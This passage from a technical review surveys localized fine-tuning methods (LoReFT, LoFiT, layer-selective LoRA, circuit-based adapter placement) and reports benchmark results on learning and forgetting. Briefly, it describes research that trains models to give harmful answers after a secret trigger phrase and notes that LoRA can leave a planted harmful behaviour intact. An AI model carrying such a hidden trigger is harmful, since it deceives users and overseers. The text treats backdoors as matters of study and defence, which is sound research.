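Here s is the hidden state from a different input. If R captures the country a city belongs to, inserting the coordinates from a prompt about Rome into a prompt about Paris should make the model answer "Italy" when asked for the country. Researchers train R to make such swaps succeed as often as possible. LoReFT keeps the formula but replaces Rs with the learned Wh + b, so it needs no second input. It trains R, W and b together to produce the right answers on a task.

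Without the second input, LoReFT also loses the causal evidence that a swap can provide. A successful swap suggests that the model already represents the concept in that subspace, but a trained LoReFT vector may push the model in a direction it never used before. *ReFT* acknowledges that the method may work by creating new causal pathways.

The researchers chose where LoReFT intervenes by hyperparameter search, not by causal analysis of the task. They tried different sets of layers and different numbers of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, then kept the settings that scored best on development data. For commonsense questions, they reused the settings that had worked best on school mathematics problems, so those locations are unlikely to be specific to commonsense.

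LoReFT still beat LoRA on eight commonsense tests, where LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA. It did so while training parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's size, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. On arithmetic it scored lower than LoRA, 42.6% against 46.9%, perhaps because a change to the prompt has less influence as the model writes out a long chain of reasoning. In a test of following instructions, judges preferred Llama-2 7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time after LoReFT and 80.9% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA and full fine-tuning scores came from earlier papers. None of these experiments measured whether training damaged the model's other abilities.

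In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues measured the side effects of a descendant of LoReFT. They trained steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the hidden states of one layer, to make models bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose the layer in advance, near the middle of the model. One version added the vector at every token, including those the model generated, and the other only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of a small set of school mathematics problems. It solved 6.6% with the vector at every token and 78.2% with the vector at four tokens. The four-token version also scored higher for steering on these problems, at 1.04 out of 2 compared with 0.75, so its higher accuracy wasn't simply the result of weaker steering.

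In two smaller Gemma models, the four-token version again preserved much more accuracy, but it steered less, so part of the benefit there may come from a weaker intervention. Even in Qwen, it lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points, while asking for the concept in the prompt lowered it by less than 4. Bao and colleagues compared LoReFT's steering with that of their vectors but did not test LoReFT for side effects.

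### LoFiT: choosing heads, then training offsets

LoFiT (Localized Fine-Tuning on LLM Representations) adds an explicit search for the right place. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, work with the output vector z of each attention head and keep the original weights frozen throughout. In the first step, they give every head a vector A of scaling factors and train these factors on the task:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

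The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A penalty pulls the factors towards zero, so a head ends up with large factors only if rescaling it helps the task. The researchers rank the heads by the length of A, keep the top few per cent and discard the factors. In the second step they train one offset vector v for each selected head:

z ← z + v

The final model keeps only these offsets from training. In Llama 2-7B, 96 heads with 128 outputs each require about 12,000 trained parameters, compared with 4.19 million for LoRA. The paper reports 200 times fewer parameters than LoRA and 20 times fewer than RED, another method that edits hidden states, though its table of parameter counts shows an even larger saving over LoRA. Even counting the discarded scaling factors, LoFiT trains about 3% as many parameters as LoRA.

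With at most 500 training examples per task, LoFiT averaged 74.1% and LoRA 72.6% on tests of truthfulness and reasoning in Llama 2-7B. In Gemma-7B, LoRA averaged 77.1% and LoFiT 75.9%. LoRA also did slightly better on commonsense and mathematics questions. These comparisons did not include full fine-tuning.

The selection step identifies heads that training can usefully rescale, whereas activation patching looks for the heads responsible for what the model already does. Yin and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads mattered by training offsets in the same number of heads chosen in other ways. Across three models and three tasks, LoFiT's heads averaged 73.4% and random heads 69.4%. Heads chosen with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using a head's output, averaged 71.9%. Selecting heads by this correlational evidence therefore gave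 more than half of LoFiT's improvement over random choice.

The advantage of LoFiT's heads over random ones varied widely between tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama 2-7B reached 58.1% with LoFiT's heads and 46.6% with random ones. On MQuAKE, which tests reasoning from altered facts, the gap was only 1.5 points. In Llama 2-13B, random heads did slightly better on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships.

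A second test used heads selected for a different task. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B some of these heads did worse than random ones. Performance on MQuAKE also fell, but CLUTRR performance did not depend on using heads selected for that task. This is good evidence that location can matter, since the number of trained parameters stayed the same. The CLUTRR result also suggests that some tasks are easy enough to learn in many parts of the model.

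Training the offsets mattered more than the choice of heads to apply them to. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, selects heads with the linear probe but computes the offsets from differences between true and false answers instead of training them. It scored 33.4% on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B, compared with 57.1% for trained offsets in heads chosen by the same kind of probe.

Yin and colleagues also measured side effects, though only in one case study. They trained Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA and tested it on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

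| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT learned the target at least as well as the other methods, and its performance didn't drop on the other three tests. But the comparison didn't include randomly chosen heads, so we can't tell from it whether the choice of heads contributed. Pinpoint tuning, a method for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), also trains selected heads but chooses them by causal analysis.

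### Surgical fine-tuning: the best layer depends on the change

Training only well-chosen layers had already worked in image recognition. Practitioners usually retrained the last few layers and kept the earlier ones, assuming that early layers detect features useful for any task. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, instead trained one block at a time and froze the rest.

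The best block to train depended on what had changed in the data. When the images were noisy or blurred, training the first block worked best, beating full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on a standard set of corrupted images. When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of objects, a middle block was best. When only the labels changed, for example if every label 0 became a 9, the last layer was best. In all the main comparisons, training the best single block beat training the whole network.

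Training the wrong block could give lower accuracy than full fine-tuning. On tissue images from different hospitals, training only the embedding layer at the input gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning and 87.5% for the last three layers. On satellite images the order reversed, with 44.9% for the last three layers, 38.9% for full fine-tuning and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

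Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of new data. If most layers already suit the new task, training them on a few examples only fits them to quirks of those examples. They proved a version of this for an idealized two-layer network. In that network, training only the first layer adapts it to the new kind of input and preserves the old knowledge, while training both layers also distorts the second. In practice, the advantage of training only some layers over full fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew.

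The researchers also tried choosing layers automatically, based on the size of each layer's gradients relative to its weights. This took less compute than testing every block and beat full fine-tuning, but it did not beat tuning the best block. The main experiments measured accuracy only on the new data, so they don't show how much of the original task the models forgot. Damage did build up in one experiment, where a model kept adapting to a stream of unlabelled, corrupted images. Training all layers reduced its accuracy on that stream from 46.5% to 1.8%, while training the first block raised it to 49.0%.

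### Layer-selective adapters in language models

Researchers have used at least three kinds of evidence to decide where adapters should change a language model. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) started from a version of causal tracing that corrupts random tokens instead of the subject and measures the recovery of the whole correct answer. The effect was largest in the lower layers of Llama2-7B, but higher up in copies fine-tuned on mathematics or code.

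The researchers concluded that lower layers hold general knowledge and need protection. L2-LoRA therefore keeps adapters in every layer but penalizes changes more heavily where the tracing score is high:

loss = task loss + η · Σ sℓ ‖ΔWℓ‖²

Here sℓ is the tracing score of layer ℓ, ΔWℓ is the change the adapters make to that layer, and η is the overall strength of the penalty. This reverses the reasoning behind ROME, in which a high tracing score is a reason to edit a layer.

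To save tracing time, the researchers replaced the measured scores with a fixed schedule. The penalty is at full strength in the lowest third of the layers, falls along a cubic curve in the middle third and stays at its minimum in the top third. They based the schedule's general shape on causal tracing, but didn't use tracing to set the penalty for the particular model or task.

On the target task, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama2-7B scored 65.3% with L2-LoRA, compared with 60.6% with LoRA and 66.5% with full fine-tuning. The researchers measured side effects with MMLU, on which Llama-7B scored 29.8% before any training. After training on commonsense questions, it scored 28.3% with L2-LoRA and 23.1% with LoRA. The LoRA figure came from another paper, however, and LoRA scored 25.7% in a second experiment that began with the same training data. After two further tasks the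 scores were 23.6% and 23.3%. Guessing on this four-choice exam gives about 25%, so a starting score of 29.8% leaves little room to measure lost knowledge.

Part of the improvement may come from penalizing changes at all, since Zhang and colleagues report no control with the same penalty in every layer. Their tests of which layers to unfreeze are better evidence that location matters. Training the two lowest layers lowered MMLU from 44.0% to 40.4% and left an arithmetic score unchanged at 3.3%. Training the two highest layers left MMLU almost unchanged at 43.9% and raised the arithmetic score to 13.4%. A developer could find this difference without tracing, by training the lowest and highest layers separately and comparing the scores.

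A second approach looks for layers where the hidden states change abruptly. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, use a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y are the hidden states of the same inputs at two layers, with the average subtracted, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

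where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure is close to 1 when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way. A layer that has low average similarity to its neighbours counts as critical. The ranking needs no data from the new task and changed little between test sets. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the clearest shift lay between layers 8 and 14 of 32.

Liu and colleagues trained only the five most critical layers of that model on two datasets. Within the first 50 steps, its loss on test examples fell almost as far as with full fine-tuning and further than when they trained the five least critical layers. The least critical layers are a weak control because they are expected to do badly under the method, and random layers might have performed in between. They did not test whether the models lost general abilities.

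They also did the reverse, freezing the critical layers while training on data that taught the model to give harmful answers after a secret trigger phrase. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 35% of responses received the worst harmfulness rating after full fine-tuning. Freezing the five least critical layers reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five most critical ones reduced it to 9%. The larger reduction from freezing the most critical layers supports the ranking, but freezing them may also hinder useful learning.

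The third approach, Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, chooses layers by depth. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models before and after fine-tuning and found the largest differences in the final layers. They thought new information was overwriting old information there, so they proposed training the more stable middle layers instead. To test this, they divided each model into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant.

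In OLMo2-7B, adapters in the second segment alone reached 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. The improvement was only 3 points in the larger models, where the best choice was the middle three segments for 13B and the second and third for 32B. Training only an end segment usually did worse than training all layers. The best combination differed between models, so choosing it after seeing the results makes the method look better than a rule fixed in advance would. With the layers divided more finely, into ten segments, scores on a test of recognizing toxic text were highest across the middle segments and fell from 47.7% for the fifth to 38.2% for the last.

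Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. On one set of prompts, OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 14.53 before training, 14.70 after LoRA in all layers and 14.54 after LoRA in two middle segments. Perplexity rose less when they trained only the middle segments, but even training all layers raised it by only about 1%. The combination of segments they tested for retention also differs from the one that did best on GSM8K in the same model, so the results don't show that a single update achieved both the best GSM8K score and the smaller rise in perplexity.

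These methods are based on conflicting ideas about which layers should change most. L2-LoRA lets the top third of the model change most freely, while Mid-Block tuning avoids the top fifth. Zhao and colleagues avoid the layers that fine-tuning changes most, whereas Liu and colleagues choose the layers where they expect fine-tuning to have the most effect. Each method has improved on some baseline, so such improvements are weak evidence for the theory behind the choice of layers. Comparing causal selection directly with random selection is a stricter test.

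### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

All the adapter methods above rely on the more basic assumption that LoRA already does less damage than full fine-tuning, even when it covers every layer. The best-known evidence comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, and measured forgetting with three tests of commonsense and science. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

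Training on programming questions and answers left the average on the three tests at 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. But LoRA had also learned less, which could explain the difference. The rank-256 result is more informative because LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the programming test (0.498 and 0.497) and still forgot less. In mathematics, the two methods retained almost the same amount, 0.567 for LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less when both methods fitted the task equally well, but more when the learning rate was high.

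Later results are less favourable to LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) put LoRA adapters in all attention and linear layers and found comparable forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that translation required a smaller change to the model than code or mathematics had. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model lost a substantial part of its earlier skills under ordinary LoRA, and a penalty on changes that mattered to those skills recovered about 4 percentage points.

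The closest match in learning appears in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which counts the questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B learned and forgot when trained on four datasets:

| Dataset | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgot, full | Forgot, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-C | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CSQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |

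The adapters were only in the attention layers, so the update was strictly localized, but it gave no consistent protection. However, the model was small, and the experiment used plain gradient descent at one learning rate.

Even when LoRA clearly forgets less than full fine-tuning, it sometimes performs worse overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that rank-8 LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two programming benchmarks when used on a reasoning model. The researchers suggest that the adapters may have been too small to adapt to the training data, so part of that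 loss may reflect poor learning rather than forgetting. Forgetting can also be useful. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) notes that LoRA often leaves a planted harmful behaviour in place where full fine-tuning would weaken it.

Small differences between adapter methods deserve particular caution. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. Only nine documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, and only seven documented choosing the learning rate separately for each. In the review's own comparison of six methods, with tuned learning rates and similar numbers of trained parameters, ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, although some variants learned the tasks slightly better.

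Li and colleagues then looked for the source of the forgetting within the weight matrices. Like Chavan and colleagues, they separated each matrix into directions ordered by strength. They then restored one group of directions at a time to its original state. For all six methods, restoring the strongest directions, which Chavan and colleagues froze during training, reduced forgetting most on average.

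## Where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes

Localized fine-tuning can work only if training a small part of the model is enough for it to learn the task. One way to look for such a part is to fine-tune the whole model and compare it with the original.

This comparison shows where training made changes, but not whether training only those places would have worked. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b. Both start at 1, and the correct output is 4. Gradient descent moves both weights to 2. Copying only the new value of a into the original model gives an output of 2, so that change alone isn't sufficient. But training a alone would move it to 4 and solve the task. Full fine-tuning finds one solution, and there may be another that changes fewer weights.

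### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, changed 85 to 94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens good answers and weakens bad ones, changed 4 to 32%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning changed 14% of the weights.

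These weights were spread across the layers, with a similar proportion of entries changing in nearly every weight matrix except the normalization weights, which hardly changed. A developer therefore could not target this small set of weights by choosing layers or attention heads. The change to each matrix also had nearly the maximum possible rank, so a small LoRA adapter could not reproduce it exactly.

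The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights would match full training. They noted which weights had changed, returned to the original model and repeated the training with all other weights frozen. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests and the fully trained one 40.3%. With PRIME, which scores answers that the model generates during training, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test and the fully trained one 69.8%. In both cases, the two models' weights agreed to within 0.0001.

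A restricted update can therefore reproduce full reinforcement learning, but here the developer had to finish the full training to find out which weights to train. An earlier run with a different random seed is only a partial guide, because about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

The small percentages partly depend on numerical precision. Mukherjee and colleagues counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, and the models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change. Supervised fine-tuning changed most weights in the same format, so the two kinds of training do differ, but part of the difference may be in how far they move the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse changes mainly to training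 on answers close to those the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on selected answers from the model itself also changed few weights.

### How much the activations change

The apparent size of a change also depends on what researchers measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the hidden states of Gemma 3 1B before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 examples of this task, the cosine similarity between old and new hidden states, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22 of 26. Even at 0.960, the change can be substantial, because the difference between two vectors of equal length with that similarity is 28% as long as either vector.

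Chopra then passed the same hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The similarity measured on these features was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. These figures may exaggerate the change, because a small shift can push a feature below the threshold at which it counts as active. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one poorly. Both measures still show the largest change in the deepest layer tested, which agrees with the layer comparisons behind Mid-Block tuning.

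Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained to treat false claims about baking as true or to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and the original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

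These average differences contained information about the training data. One model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences. When the researchers added its average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to results like this identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

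The researchers suspect overfitting. All the training samples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by learning a constant shift towards that subject, which then affects every input. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfit. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but the model sometimes learned the intended content less well.

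Changing the data therefore reduced this side effect without restricting which weights could change. A localized update that does less damage than full fine-tuning on narrow data still needs to be compared with full fine-tuning on mixed data.

### Size of change and causal importance

Fine-tuning can change a component a lot without affecting the answer if later layers don't use the change, and it may change a component the task depends on very little if that component already works well. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured change and importance separately in four fully fine-tuned models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, using six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

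Change was measured by how far each layer's attention patterns had shifted and how much better its hidden states predicted the answer. Importance was measured by attribution patching on the connections between components, and the 400 highest-scoring connections were kept. The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. The 400 connections were concentrated in relatively few layers, while the attention changes were spread more evenly.

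The researchers checked this estimated ranking with actual patching. Corrupting the top 400 connections reduced performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. The ranking therefore identified connections that matter more than average, though the damage from corrupting random ones suggests that many others matter too.

They also compared the top 400 connections of different tasks. The more connections two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to harm the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that changes to these components contribute to the harm. The result also suggests that localization could be used to choose which components to protect, as well as which to train.

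The importance scores of Li, Sen and colleagues cover everything the fine-tuned model uses for the task, including abilities it already had. Asiaee isolates what fine-tuning added by giving the original and fully fine-tuned models the same input and copying a component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original (activation patching). The component's score is the share of fine-tuning's improvement in the reference answer's likelihood that this patch recovers.

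Asiaee applied this to Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, after fine-tuning it separately on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The table shows how much of the improvement came back when the highest-scoring components were patched at the same time.

| Task | Top 3 (%) | Top 5 (%) | Top 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22 | 34 | 69 |
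| MMLU | 74 | 93 | 98 |
| PubMedQA | 92 | 103 | 102 |

Values above 100% mean the patched model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned one. In every task, most of the top five components were MLP blocks.

The models learned little about the subjects in MMLU and PubMedQA, where the results look highly localized. Accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance, and 89% of the gain in likelihood came from predicting that the text ends after the answer letter. The PubMedQA model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. On GSM8K, predicting the end of the text accounted for only 6% of the gain, and five components recovered just a third of the gain. A simple answering habit may depend on a few components even if a harder skill does not.

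These experiments also show that how much a component changes can be a bad guide to its importance. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, patching the five components with the highest patching scores recovered 94% of the improvement on PubMedQA. Patching the five whose activations had changed most made the original model worse, by an amount equal to 71% of the improvement.

Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters of equal size in different blocks of Pythia-410M. On GSM8K, adapters in blocks containing the heads with the highest causal scores had an average test loss of 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random blocks and 1.227 for lower-rank adapters spread across every block. On the other two tasks, choosing blocks by causal score worked best, but the advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. So the components that accounted for much of the improvement after full fine-tuning were not clearly better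 places to train. The test may underestimate causal selection, because Asiaee chose blocks by their attention heads even though most of the top-ranked components were MLP blocks.

### Circuits that change during training

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, followed circuits through training on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. They found a circuit at each of several checkpoints by attribution patching, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then calculated a change rate:

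change rate = average over checkpoints of (number that changed since the last checkpoint ÷ number in the initial circuit)

Connections in the circuit changed at two to three times the rate of components, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Part of this gap may come from how changes are counted, since a component can remain in the circuit while most of its connections change. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little.

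A connection has no weights of its own to train, because its strength depends on what one component adds to the residual stream and how another responds to it. To turn the finding into a training method, the researchers therefore added up the changes in connections for each layer. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives rank-32 adapters to the five layers with the most change and rank-8 adapters to the rest. The control gives the rank-32 adapters to five randomly chosen layers and trains the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy for Pythia-1.4B, in per cent.

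| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | Larger adapters in random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 91.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

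CircuitLoRA beat the random choice of layers on every task, by more than 10 points on number sequences. Its learning rates may explain some of this lead. Wang and colleagues set a separate rate for the five chosen layers, and on number sequences it was twice the rate for the other layers, but they list no separate rate for the random layers. They also did not test whether the models kept their other abilities.

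CircuitLoRA needs the circuit from after training, so the developer must fine-tune the model once to find the circuit and then again to use it. A circuit from related tasks may sometimes work instead. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, choosing layers from the combined circuits of the two simpler tasks gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers.

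A developer who localizes before training has only the original model's circuit to work from, and training may change that circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how circuits changed during training in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B by adding up the changes in the causal effects of all connections. Attention connections changed more than MLP connections. Even on a pronoun task that the model already answered with over 85% accuracy, training replaced many of the critical components.

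The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. One version could change every weight. The others could change only 800 weight matrices, chosen either from the original model's circuit or at random with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training the circuit's matrices gave better accuracy than training everything but had no substantial advantage over training the random selection, so the causal analysis used to find the circuit added little in this test.

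Two results suggest that the circuit was outdated rather than useless. Choosing components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. Selecting more components from the original circuit made causal selection outperform random selection, presumably because the larger set included more of the components that became important later.

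*Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that localization has seemed to work for factual knowledge because MLP circuits change relatively little. When the model had to unlearn hazardous biology, components chosen by causal analysis scored 73.6% for forgetting and 45.7% for retained ability, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% for random components. When it had to unlearn a copying skill that depends on attention, the two differences were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. This pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is modest because even the advantage on biology is small.

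### Predicting which components will matter

One response to an outdated circuit is to revise the chosen weights during training, as some unlearning methods do. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, instead try to predict each component's importance after fine-tuning before the main training begins. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model briefly on 1% of the data, for one pass at 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, Δθ, gives the direction in which training starts.
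2. Use attribution patching to calculate each component's importance, E(θ), in the original model.
3. Estimate S, the gradient of E with respect to the weights, which describes how the importance changes as the weights move.
4. Extend the short training step by a factor K and predict the later importance.
5. Repeat the prediction for ten values of K, average the results and rank the components.

The formula for the fourth step is

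predicted importance = E(θ) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

The method predicts the change in importance by averaging the gradients at the start and end of the extended path and multiplying by the path's length. For example, component A might have a fixed importance of 3, while component B has importance θ², with θ starting at 1. If the short run moves θ to 1.1, then Δθ is 0.1, and extending the path with K = 10 takes θ to 2. The gradient of θ² is 2θ, so it is 2 at the start of the path and 4 at the end. B's predicted importance is therefore 1 + ½ · (2 + 4) · 1 = 4, which ranks it above A. Measuring importance directly after the short run would give B 1.21 and still rank A first.

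The prediction assumes that training continues in the direction of the short run. Averaging over K allows for different distances but not for a change of direction. Choosing a suitable range for K is also difficult. The researchers chose it for each task by comparing their predictions with a fully fine-tuned model, which a developer would not yet have. They did find a pattern that could replace this comparison. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks on which the model started near zero accuracy, and values up to 10 for tasks it already did fairly well.

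The researchers used the ranking in two ways. The neuron-level version trains the top 20% of individual weights, which they call neurons. The component-level version puts LoRA adapters on all the weight matrices and gives the more important matrices higher LoRA ranks, averaging 8 overall. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy, in per cent, under different ways of choosing the weights or LoRA ranks.

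| Basis for the choice | Logic, neuron level | Arithmetic, neuron level | Logic, component level | Arithmetic, component level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No localization | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Importance in the original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Importance after the short run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted importance | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

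The arithmetic results are strong evidence for choosing parameters by looking ahead, because the random control trained the same number of parameters. Most of the improvement came from measuring importance after the short run, which is simpler than making the full prediction. The full prediction had a clearer advantage on harder arithmetic, with numbers of up to seven digits or calculations of up to six steps, where the simpler choices lost accuracy quickly.

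The comparison with full fine-tuning is much weaker. The fully fine-tuned model scored only 15.7% on the arithmetic questions, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven options. All methods used the same learning rate and three passes through the data, which evidently did not suit full fine-tuning. The tasks were also artificial. Each answer was a single token, and some wrong options in the arithmetic questions were strings of random letters.

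On a set of general benchmarks, the component-level version averaged 61.5% after arithmetic training, compared with 59.7% for CircuitLoRA. But the comparison with components chosen at random or from the original model covers only accuracy on the new task, so it can't show whether better predicting where fine-tuning makes its changes reduces damage to the model's other abilities.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* also tests the predictions directly by comparing the predicted 50 most important components with the actual top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. Across four simple language tasks, 28 to 36% of the predicted components were in the fine-tuned model's top 50, compared with 18 to 24% of the original model's top 50. On arithmetic, about 31% of the predicted components were in the fine-tuned model's top 50, although training with the predicted ranks reached 100% accuracy. A localized update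 can evidently learn a task without closely reproducing which components full fine-tuning makes important.

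## Whether causal tracing predicts where an edit works

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. For individual facts, the tracing effect often peaks at other layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on individual facts and found almost no relation between the tracing results and the success of the edit.

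### Tracing and editing the same facts

The experiment used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. Many facts peaked outside the range that MEMIT edits, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. (These numbers count from 1, so ROME's usual layer in GPT-J is 6 here, not 5.)

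They then used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 in separate trials. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement, where P is the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

A strong tracing effect at layer 6 did not predict that a fact would be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The negative sign means little in practice, because edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average and the scores hardly differed between facts.

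Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict rewrite scores across all the layers combined. A regression given only the layer, which predicts that layer's average score for every fact, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores (R²). The tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. The two together accounted for 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

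### How much the regression can show

The exact choice of layer mattered less than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The reported prediction errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is possible only if edits at the last layer scored close to zero. The 94.7% figure therefore mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the others.

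Edits at the final layer fail for a reason unrelated to where facts are stored. ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and no attention block remains after the final layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Almost every edit at the other layers succeeded, so there was very little variation in edit success for causal tracing to explain.

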